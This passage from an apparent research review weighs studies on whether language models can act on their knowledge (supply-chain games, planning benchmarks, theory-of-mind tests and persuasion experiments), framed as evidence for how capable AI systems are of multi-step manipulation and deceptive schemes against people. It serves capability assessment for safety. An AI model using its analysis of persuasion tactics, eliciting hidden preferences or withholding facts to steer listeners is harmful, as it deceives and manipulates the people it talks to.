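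Reasoning in writing does seem to help a model act on what it knows. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used its internal state to estimate where it believed it was, and its moves to infer how much it valued each position. Their *belief-action gap* is how much less value a move has than the best possible move, according to those estimates. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The inferred values are rough, since they predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. But some failures are clear without these estimates, including three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and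 then walked into it.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning and inserted the claim that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. Text in the model's context therefore strongly affected what it did. This doesn't establish that text it read in pretraining has the same effect, but it makes a general barrier between words and actions implausible.

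Agents also have to decide when to use a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, first asked four small models each question ten times without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered a calculator for sums and a search engine for factual questions. The models made the wrong decision on 26.5% to 54.0% of the sums and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Some of these errors were harmless, as when Qwen3-8B used the calculator on sums it could reliably do alone. But on 39% of all the sums, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator and didn't use it.

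In the two models whose errors Cheng and colleagues traced, a probe could usually detect whether the model needed the tool, and most errors arose between that internal signal and the decision about whether to call it. When they used the probe to force or block tool calls, wrong decisions fell by 35% to 77%, and for Qwen3-8B on sums the error rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. A user could not do this through prompts, because it requires access to the model's internals, but it did not require teaching the model any new arithmetic.

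When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers were poor, and one model answered no to every factual question. The models contained useful information that was missing from their answers. Sceptics about textual knowledge expect the opposite, that models will make fluent statements without underlying knowledge.

A newer study, *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026), used card and board games to test open models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. It found them weak both at judging the hidden state of a game and at acting on their judgements. The beliefs they stated about the hidden state were far from correct. When the models' actions responded to the state of play at all, those of Qwen and Mistral matched their stated beliefs more often than chance, by 19 and 17 percentage points, but OLMo's did not. Acting more consistently on their beliefs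 would have helped these models little, because the beliefs themselves were poor.

### Seeing the problem and responding badly

The strongest models in any of these studies played the manager of an electronics importer. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses this task to separate whether an agent loses money because it misreads its situation or because it reads it correctly but acts badly. Each game lasts 26 weeks. Six hidden problems can occur, including a congested port, a failing supplier and a closed canal. The agent sees only weekly reports of signs such as how long ships are waiting for a berth. It places an order and must write down its reasons, so the researchers can see what problems it thinks it has.

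They compare the agent's total cost with two others. One comes from a simple rule that keeps topping the stock up to a fixed level and ignores all the warning signs. The other comes from a program that reads the same reports as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden problem and picks the action that looks cheapest. The agent's skill is

(cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of program)

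so that 0 means no better than the simple rule and 1 means as good as the program. In one game the simple rule cost $9,101, the program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. The program had one advantage, since it knew the true probabilities of each kind of trouble and the models had only a description in words.

Four commercial models each played 50 games in the middle of 2026, and all of them noticed 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began. Their average skill varied far more:

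| Model | Problems noticed | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The bottom two models would have saved money on average by ignoring the reports and following the simple rule. So the gap between diagnosing a problem and acting on the diagnosis remained in models much stronger than Gemma2, at least on a long task with several things going wrong at once.

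Deb and Krishnan also report that in games with long disruptions, models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. These percentages don't measure how often models failed to act. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34% of the bad weeks it diagnosed and in only 19% of the bad weeks it missed, presumably because the worst weeks were the easiest to notice. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier.

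In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port and then stopped ordering by sea. After its shelves had been empty for two weeks, it wrote that it already had 104 units on the way and needed no more, although many of those units were stuck behind the blocked port. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rates for four weeks, flew goods in, and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week.

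It is debatable whether these are failures to act on knowledge, because a model can know that a port is blocked without knowing how much to order while it is blocked. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a bad reason for ordering nothing and then ordered nothing, so its action matched what it had written. In the bandit study, by contrast, the model wrote down the right action and took a different one. STOCKTAKE shows that a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a good response, which matters in practice, but some of the shortfall comes from not knowing what to do.

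The study also doesn't settle whether better elicitation would help. The prompt gave the rules but no advice on strategy, and each model played each game once. Deb and Krishnan leave testing prompts that coach the models to later work. A few sentences about counting delayed goods separately might have prevented Claude Sonnet 5's mistake, or the model might have misjudged its orders in another way.

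### From buttons to conversation

If the same gap holds for manipulation, a model that can explain a bias will often fail to spot it in the person it is talking to, or will try to exploit it clumsily. How much this protects people depends on the scheme. A fraudster who sends 10,000 messages can still succeed if 4,000 of them fail. A long deception is more fragile. If it takes ten moves, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real deceptions can survive some mistakes because people forgive odd remarks, but small failures of execution still matter more as a scheme gets longer.

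Models could plausibly fail at manipulation in ways similar to the failures in STOCKTAKE. A model might notice that its target has become suspicious but carry on as before, or reassure the target so much that it makes matters worse. In either case, it would pass a test that measured only whether it had noticed the suspicion.

The bandit result is a weaker guide to whether a model can carry out manipulation. The model in that task had to turn a calculation into the name of a button, and the models in the strategic games had to turn an estimate into a letter. Models get little practice at either from human writing, but plenty at persuasion. In the bandit task, the algorithm also gives one right button at each step, whereas there are many decent replies to a customer who wants to think it over.

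The mistake models make in bandit tasks could still carry over to persuasion. A model that gets a friendly response to its first argument might repeat it for the rest of the conversation and never learn that another would have worked better. But a bandit task returns only a number, while a person who isn't persuaded will often explain why, which suggests what to try next.

In conversation, a model could even apply an idea it can't explain, just as some market traders haggle well but can't explain how. Tests that require a correct definition first would miss this, because they drop every concept the model can't define.

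## From planning knowledge to executable plans

Most schemes for gaining money or power take several steps, and each step has to make the next one possible. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models can't arrange steps in this way. He thinks people believe they can because they mistake general knowledge about planning for plans that would work.

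Kambhampati divides planning into two parts. One is knowing what each action requires, what it changes, and which recipes have worked before. The other is assembling actions into a sequence in which no step blocks or undoes another and no two steps need the same money or tools. He grants that models are good at supplying the knowledge but denies that they can do the assembly. His example is "wedding plans". A model's advice to choose a date, book a venue and send invitations looks like a plan, but nobody carries it out exactly as written, and the couple sort out the conflicts themselves.

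Kambhampati calls what models do instead *approximate retrieval*. A model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing patterns from many texts, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The model's plan will therefore resemble plans that worked, but nothing has checked that this one will work. He compares testing models to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to reason out an answer, but a good answer now probably means the candidate has practised on old interview questions.

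### A plan that fails although every step makes sense

Suppose a choir has $200 and wants to put on a concert, for which it expects to sell $1,200 of tickets. A model might suggest booking the hall, printing tickets, selling them, and paying the hall's $500 deposit from the ticket money. Choirs do all of these things, but this hall requires the deposit at booking, before any ticket money arrives, so the choir can't pay it.

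Planning researchers expose such conflicts by writing down each action's *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and its *effects*, the changes it makes.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hall | Choir has $500 | Choir has a booking; cash falls by $500 |
| Print tickets | Choir has a booking and $50 | Choir has tickets; cash falls by $50 |
| Sell tickets | Choir has tickets | Cash rises by $1,200 |

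Changing the order doesn't help. Only sales bring in money, sales need tickets, tickets need a booking, and a booking needs $500. With these three actions there is no plan that works, so the choir needs another action, such as borrowing from a member. Borrowing $300 covers the deposit but leaves nothing for the printer. Borrowing $350 works:

| Step | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | $200 |
| Borrow $350 | $550 |
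| Book the hall | $50 |
| Print tickets | $0 |
| Sell tickets | $1,200 |
| Repay the loan | $850 |

In the simplest formal version, which leaves out quantities such as money, a state *s* is a set of facts. An agent can take action *a* if all its preconditions are in *s*, and the new state is then

(*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where del(*a*) is the set of facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) is the set it makes true. A plan is valid if the agent can take every action when its turn comes and the final state includes the goal.

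Older models often fail in the way the choir's first plan does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. Of the plans that failed on solvable tasks, 89% contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Ten of the fifty tasks had no solution, like the choir's before anyone offered a loan, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. The best result fell from 78% to 40% when the models acted one step at a time, although they could still have planned everything first. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

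None of these models had the training in long reasoning that newer ones have, but more reasoning may help with some tasks more than others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that larger size and longer reasoning made small open models better at judging whether an action was possible now, but hardly better at judging what could eventually be reached.

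### Blocks with disguised names

Kambhampati's evidence comes mainly from Blocksworld, a standard problem in which a player rearranges blocks into a given stack, moving one block at a time and picking up only blocks with nothing on top. His group turned this and similar problems into a public test set, *PlanBench* (2022). In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 received the rules in plain English and solved 210 of 600 problems with three to five blocks, or 35%. Kambhampati puts the figure at 30%. Of 50 people who tried one problem each, 39 (78%) solved it.

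The researchers then disguised the names. "Pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the condition of having an empty hand became "harmony". The rules stayed the same, so the change makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems, and none when the names were random strings. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus did better on the ordinary problems, solving 356, but solved none of the disguised ones.

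Kambhampati concluded that the models were retrieving answers, because a system that worked out the consequences of the rules should not depend so heavily on the names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives an example from a model trained on planning problems. When given a disguised Blocksworld task, the model tended to answer with the actions of the ordinary version, even though its instructions no longer contained them.

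However, the disguised-name test suggests that textual knowledge affects what a model can do. Ordinary names raised GPT-4's score from almost nothing to 210, and they could help only because of what it had read about blocks, hands and tables. That is a large difference in performance, even if it came from retrieval. The results did show that GPT-4 couldn't assemble a plan from unfamiliar parts, which is a serious limitation, but different from being unable to use what it had read.

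GPT-4 also did much better when it got feedback on its errors. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems that it had failed and had a checking program report the errors in each plan. GPT-4 solved 41 of them within 15 rounds of feedback, taking fewer than four rounds on average. With disguised names, it solved 5 of 50. Kambhampati recommends having a model propose plans and a reliable program check them. A choir booking a hall can get similar help from the staff, who will tell it if the deposit is due. Someone running a swindle has less room to learn from feedback, because the first mistake may prompt a call to the police.

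### Frontier models against classical planners

The results began to improve with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random ones. But o1-preview was slow. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports an average of 111 seconds for each randomly named problem, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

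Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026). They took eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, delivering packages and running a lift, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind so that models could not have seen the answers. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Each model received the complete list of actions in a formal language and had one attempt at each task, without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

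The program VAL checked every plan the models produced. It starts from the initial state, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Even a plausible plan gets no credit if it fails any of these checks.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
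| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are out of 360. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner with ordinary names and almost equalled it without them, on problems far larger than those GPT-4 had failed to solve. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But it solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do especially well when the same pattern of actions repeats.

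Random names don't completely rule out retrieval, because a model may recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure. Gemini's reasoning shows that it did so for four of the eight kinds of task, for example by working out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was the video game Sokoban. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its score. Disguising the names lowered its total by seven tasks both in the four kinds it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

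Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that takes the same time to produce each word can't do real reasoning on its own, since harder problems need more work. A reasoning model can do more work by writing more before it answers. In a Google DeepMind study, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. They take this as a sign that the model plans by simulating the moves one after another. The model found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to place.

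Bohnet and colleagues also made the steps interfere with one another more by putting two of the required blocks in each tower instead of one. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. So conflicts between goals, which Kambhampati considers the hard part of planning, made its plans less efficient but no less likely to work.

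Language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. Corrêa and colleagues ran their planners on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, often for a few seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. This difference is a good reason not to use a language model to schedule deliveries, but it doesn't count against the model's ability to plan.

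Not every recent model plans this well unaided. The 2026 version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on PlanBench. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the disguised Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 only 33%, although the grader was a language model, which is less reliable than VAL. When GPT-5.4 translated each problem into a formal list of actions and passed the list to a classical planner, it solved all of them. Classical planners are free programs that an agent with a command line could run, so we can't infer much about what an agent can do from its model's weakness at assembling plans.

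### When nobody supplies the list of actions

These results refute the sceptic's claim that nothing in a model's training supplies the ability to make an executable plan. Models can now make such plans for tasks with a complete and correct list of actions, and the best models do so about as well as programs designed only for planning. Approximate retrieval may still describe how a model recalls the usual steps for organising a wedding, but it is no longer a good reason to think that models can't put steps together.

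Acquiring the knowledge needed for planning now looks harder than Kambhampati allowed. He thought that models already had this knowledge but couldn't assemble it into a plan. In the formal tests, researchers supply the knowledge, including every precondition, and the model only has to assemble the plan. A model that has read widely knows that halls often require deposits, but it can't infer from that whether this hall requires $500 today or would hold the date for a week if asked. If the list of preconditions is wrong, a plan can pass every VAL check and still fail at the first step.

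*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether agents can work out such a list for themselves. Agents play unfamiliar video games without being told the rules or the aim. According to *Schema* (2026), the agent in the public games sees a coloured grid and has up to seven actions, whose effects it has to discover by trying them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the classical planners when it had the rules, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a good human player gets only 1% for the level, so Gemini may have solved more than 0.37% of the levels. The score is still very poor for games that people can solve without instructions.

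That was in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did this by writing its own compact set of logical rules for each game, which amounted to a list of preconditions and effects, and then planning with those rules while tracking the state in its own shorthand.

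A frontier model can now both discover the rules of a small, unfamiliar game world and plan within them. Those rules stay the same while the model experiments, but a person may react differently after a failed attempt. A clerk who has turned down one odd request, for example, may check the next one more carefully or mention it to a colleague. Whether she agrees also depends on things she hasn't said, such as whether her manager is in the room. An agent planning how to get her agreement has to guess at these from a few messages, and each attempt to find out more can change what it would take for her to agree.

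## Fitting a strategy to the person addressed

A model has to infer what a listener knows and wants from what she says, and choose its next message accordingly. One way to test whether it does this is to change one thing about the listener and keep everything else the same. Suppose a model is persuading a commuter to take the train and is about to mention the fares. The next message should change if she already knows the fares, cares more about time than money, or has just replied that the last train leaves too early. The new message should also fit what changed about her. If she complains about the last train, for example, praising the scenery doesn't address her objection.

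A model that fails this test may have misjudged what the listener thinks, or it may have judged correctly but not used that judgement when choosing what to write. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people *theory of mind*. Most tests of theory of mind in language models check only whether the judgement is correct.

### Knowing what someone thinks and using it

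In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 seemed very good at tracking what characters in a story believed, but struggled to choose actions that depended on those beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) scores the two abilities separately, using two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something. For example, a shopper might take a box of eggs to the till without knowing that some are broken. The model has to decide whether she knows about the broken eggs, whether she will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable.

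*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) ran this test and three others on three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted her behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically wrong, probably because it answered from what it had read and not from what the character could know. Saxena and colleagues noticed this kind of error when they read through the failures.

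Across the three models, the gap between recognising mental states and applying them ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on SimpleToM. On OpenToM, a test with several characters who have different information, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. The smaller gap on OpenToM is weak evidence that the models can apply what they recognise, because they got only 36% to 43% of all its questions right, and a model that is poor at both tasks also has a small gap.

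Help closed part of the gap. A reminder of the character's state of mind raised Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Answered examples also improved its predictions, but they lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change, the models couldn't reliably use what the characters thought even when researchers gave it to them in tables, and the best model scored only 42.2%.

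*Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* (ICLR 2026) introduces ToMA, a benchmark that covers cooperative and competitive situations. It also reports that models infer what others think and then choose actions that don't fit. To fix this, it proposes making the model analyse the other person's perspective before it decides. *Infusing Theory of Mind* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this works in conversation. It reports that models achieved their goals in dialogue more often when they wrote down mental states between turns.

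The best large models need less help. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models produce beliefs in characters by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe wrongly that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model can let her see it there, send her out, and then move it. In a matching question-and-answer version, the models read a story that produced the same beliefs and answered questions about them. These are the results for the 440 tasks that included a false belief:

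| Model | Answered the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of the four models showed a large knowing-doing gap, and GPT-5 showed none. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 people who did the same tasks, although its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base. The task is much easier than persuasion in one respect, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and never reply.

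Models have done worse on other tests. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that most leading models scored close to chance when they had to track what people knew and use it to predict their actions. Success seems to depend heavily on how researchers pose the problem.

### Asking before telling

All these tests give the model the information it needs, but in conversation it usually has to ask for it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether models ask.

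A listener chooses between three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the listener to choose A. The listener is a simple program, or bot, which lacks four of the facts and picks whichever proposal looks best given the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything. The persuader can't lie, but can leave facts out.

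Suppose the proposals are plans for a town square, and the listener dislikes noise, likes trees and doesn't care about parking. Plan A would reduce noise, plan B would reduce noise and add trees, and plan C would add trees and noise. Of these effects, the listener at first knows only that plan C would add trees. A change the listener likes adds 1 to a plan's score, a change it dislikes subtracts 1, and a change it doesn't know about counts as 0.

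| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A reduces noise | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, it keeps its first choice) |
| A reduces noise, C adds noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins if the listener ends up choosing plan A. Here it wins by revealing two particular facts and not mentioning plan B. But those facts work only on this listener, and one that didn't mind noise would hear them and stay with C. So the persuader should ask what the listener knows and values, work out which facts would lead it to A, and reveal those.

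A persuader who reveals facts at random will sometimes win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are ruinous and five make no difference. If the persuader picks a fact *n* times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*]

The first part is the chance of never picking a ruinous fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts turn up among the other seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six picks. Moore and colleagues used a more generous benchmark of 10%.

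In an easier version of the game, the persuader could see the listener's knowledge and values on the screen. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of these games, while people won 22%. When this information was hidden, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, whose score was not reliably above the benchmark. The model was far better than people at working out what to reveal when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, but it didn't find them out when they were hidden.

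In its first turn, o1-preview revealed about 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed about 0.5 and asked more questions. A persuader can't take a fact back, so revealing facts too soon can lose the game. None of the people had won after one turn, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

Showing o1-preview one example of a well-played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%, although the 60% is based on only 20 games. When the researchers made the model choose explicitly on each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80% of its games. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more questions in these versions of the game, but they didn't win more often.

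*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests three reasons why a model might infer what people think but fail to act on it. It might lack the ability, it might have the ability but not use it spontaneously, or the way it represents other people's beliefs internally might not be connected to how it chooses actions. The large effect of one example suggests that o1-preview had most of the ability but didn't use it unprompted. That fits the more moderate sceptical claim that models can act on their textual knowledge only with something added, though very little was added here. GPT-4o and Llama had a deeper problem, because they got the answers they needed and still couldn't use them to make a winning choice.

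### People are easier to persuade than the bot

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the researchers later repeated the game with o3, a newer reasoning model, and found the same weakness. In hidden games o3 did ask questions, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people, but it revealed about twice as many facts as people did. The researchers then replaced the bot with human listeners. Some played a role with assigned values, and others used their own. The percentages below show the share of games won.

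| Listener | o3, mind hidden | People, mind hidden | o3, mind shown | People, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human listeners, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its lead when the listener's mind was hidden could be due to chance. The samples are small (the 94% comes from 18 games), but the rise from 6% to 51% is too big to dismiss.

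The model didn't achieve this by paying more attention to the listener. In the hidden role-play games it asked only 0.4 questions per game, and the facts it revealed would have won over the bot only 2% of the time. Human listeners probably made up for some of its failings, since they could say what they wanted to know without being asked. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. There is little sign that o3 fooled the role-players into bad choices. They almost never chose worse than the bot would have on the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better.

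This weakens the sceptic's premise that carrying out a strategy requires a close fit to the particular person. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly argues that models manage social situations well without a consistent picture of how mental states cause behaviour. A rough fit may be enough with a cooperative listener, but a bank employee who only answers a caller's questions and gives no sign of what would satisfy her is much more like the bot. Moore and colleagues expect people to keep their advantage with listeners who think arguments through carefully, though they haven't tested this.

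### Choosing among persuasion strategies

Adapting can also mean switching to a different type of appeal. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models try to convince one another of false facts, such as that a man who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. Without instructions on strategy, the models kept using similar arguments, and even the best persuader struggled to succeed half the time. The researchers then told them to use one of 11 strategies, including flattery, appeals to authority and claims of scarcity. Some strategies raised success considerably (claims of scarcity raised Llama's by about 15%), but for most models no single strategy was best on every subject.

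So the models could carry out strategies they rarely chose on their own. Ju and colleagues trained the three smaller models to choose better, using up to 3,000 false facts and pairs of messages, one that had worked and one that had failed. Afterwards the models used a wider range of strategies without instructions and succeeded more often.

The listeners in that study were also models, so it is weak evidence about people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people who reported their belief after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose reports the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their belief, while the other 40 changed it a lot early on and then went part of the way back. Ordinary language models playing the listener didn't behave like this, and an automated judge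 scored them about 65 out of 100 for resemblance to a human listener, compared with 80 for real people. A model that learns to choose strategies by practising on such listeners may learn ones that don't work on people.

### Messages tailored to individuals

Much of the research on persuading real people tests a simpler kind of adaptation, in which researchers tell the model something about the person in advance. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and in half of the debates the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

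GPT-4 with this information did best. Compared with debates between two people without it, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher. For GPT-4 without the information they were 21.9% higher, which could easily be chance. A clear result for one version and an unclear one for the other don't establish that the two versions differ, so they have to be compared directly. The original paper reported that the difference between them was just statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but in September 2026 the researchers corrected the figure to *P* = 0.07 in an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). Their best estimate is that personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so personalisation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

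GPT-4's debating style also hardly changed when it had the information, at least on measures such as emotional tone and pronoun use. Human debaters who had the information did no better than those who didn't.

Other experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that political messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made them no more so, however many personal attributes the model used. PsyPost (2026) describes two American experiments with nearly 3,700 adults, in which neither tailored messages nor interactive chats did much better than one generic message. The largest trial of persuasion by chatbots also found that personalisation added little.

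Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scientific Reports* that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they were matched to a person's psychological profile, including their moral values. Some of the experiments asked people how persuasive they found a message, which is an easier test than changing their opinion.

The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a generic message moves opinion by 5 points, a message that matches the reader's values also moves it by 5, and one that clashes with them moves it by 2. A study that compares matching with clashing messages will find a 3-point benefit from tailoring, while a study that compares matching with generic messages will find none. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* argues that researchers often confuse the benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one, and its experiments show that a bad match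 can make a message less persuasive. Knowing the target may therefore help a manipulator mainly to avoid badly matched messages.

The quality of the information also matters. It is hard to tell from someone's age and education why she opposes school uniforms, but asking her a single question might reveal the reason. Even research on moral values often infers them from people's politics. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) give the example of climate messages that appeal to purity because the readers are conservatives. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, in which case its tailored messages would not have suited their readers. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they add that their result may be a lower bound on what models can do.

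Tailoring can also change what a message is about. For example, a model advertising a tent to an outgoing person might write about parties and leave out that the tent is waterproof. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) found that matching messages to personality gave weak and inconsistent results when the model could vary which product features it described. The benefit became reliable when every version kept to the product's main features and varied only in style.

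### Whether newer models still fail

GPT-5's results show that not all models still fail to act on a person's known state of mind, at least in simple settings. Most of the recent evidence for this failure comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger models share it.

It is harder to judge whether newer models still fail to ask before telling. The problem persisted in o3, from April 2025, and no later model appears to have a published score on the hidden version of MindGames. There is reason to expect improvement, since a single example fixed much of the problem in o1-preview, and GPT-6 Astra can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar video game by experimenting, which also requires gathering information before acting.

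The evidence so far suggests that good models adapt effectively to what a listener tells them, but researchers have not yet shown that the models reliably draw out what she keeps to herself. The code for MindGames is public, so testing a late-2026 model on the hidden version would be fairly easy.

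## Changing people's minds in conversation

When o3 played MindGames with human listeners, it asked them very few questions but still persuaded them about as often as people did. Other experiments compare models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

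In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated the proposal again. They were randomly assigned to discuss it with a commercial model or a human persuader, or, as a control, to chat with ChatGPT about something other than politics. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six or seven turns.

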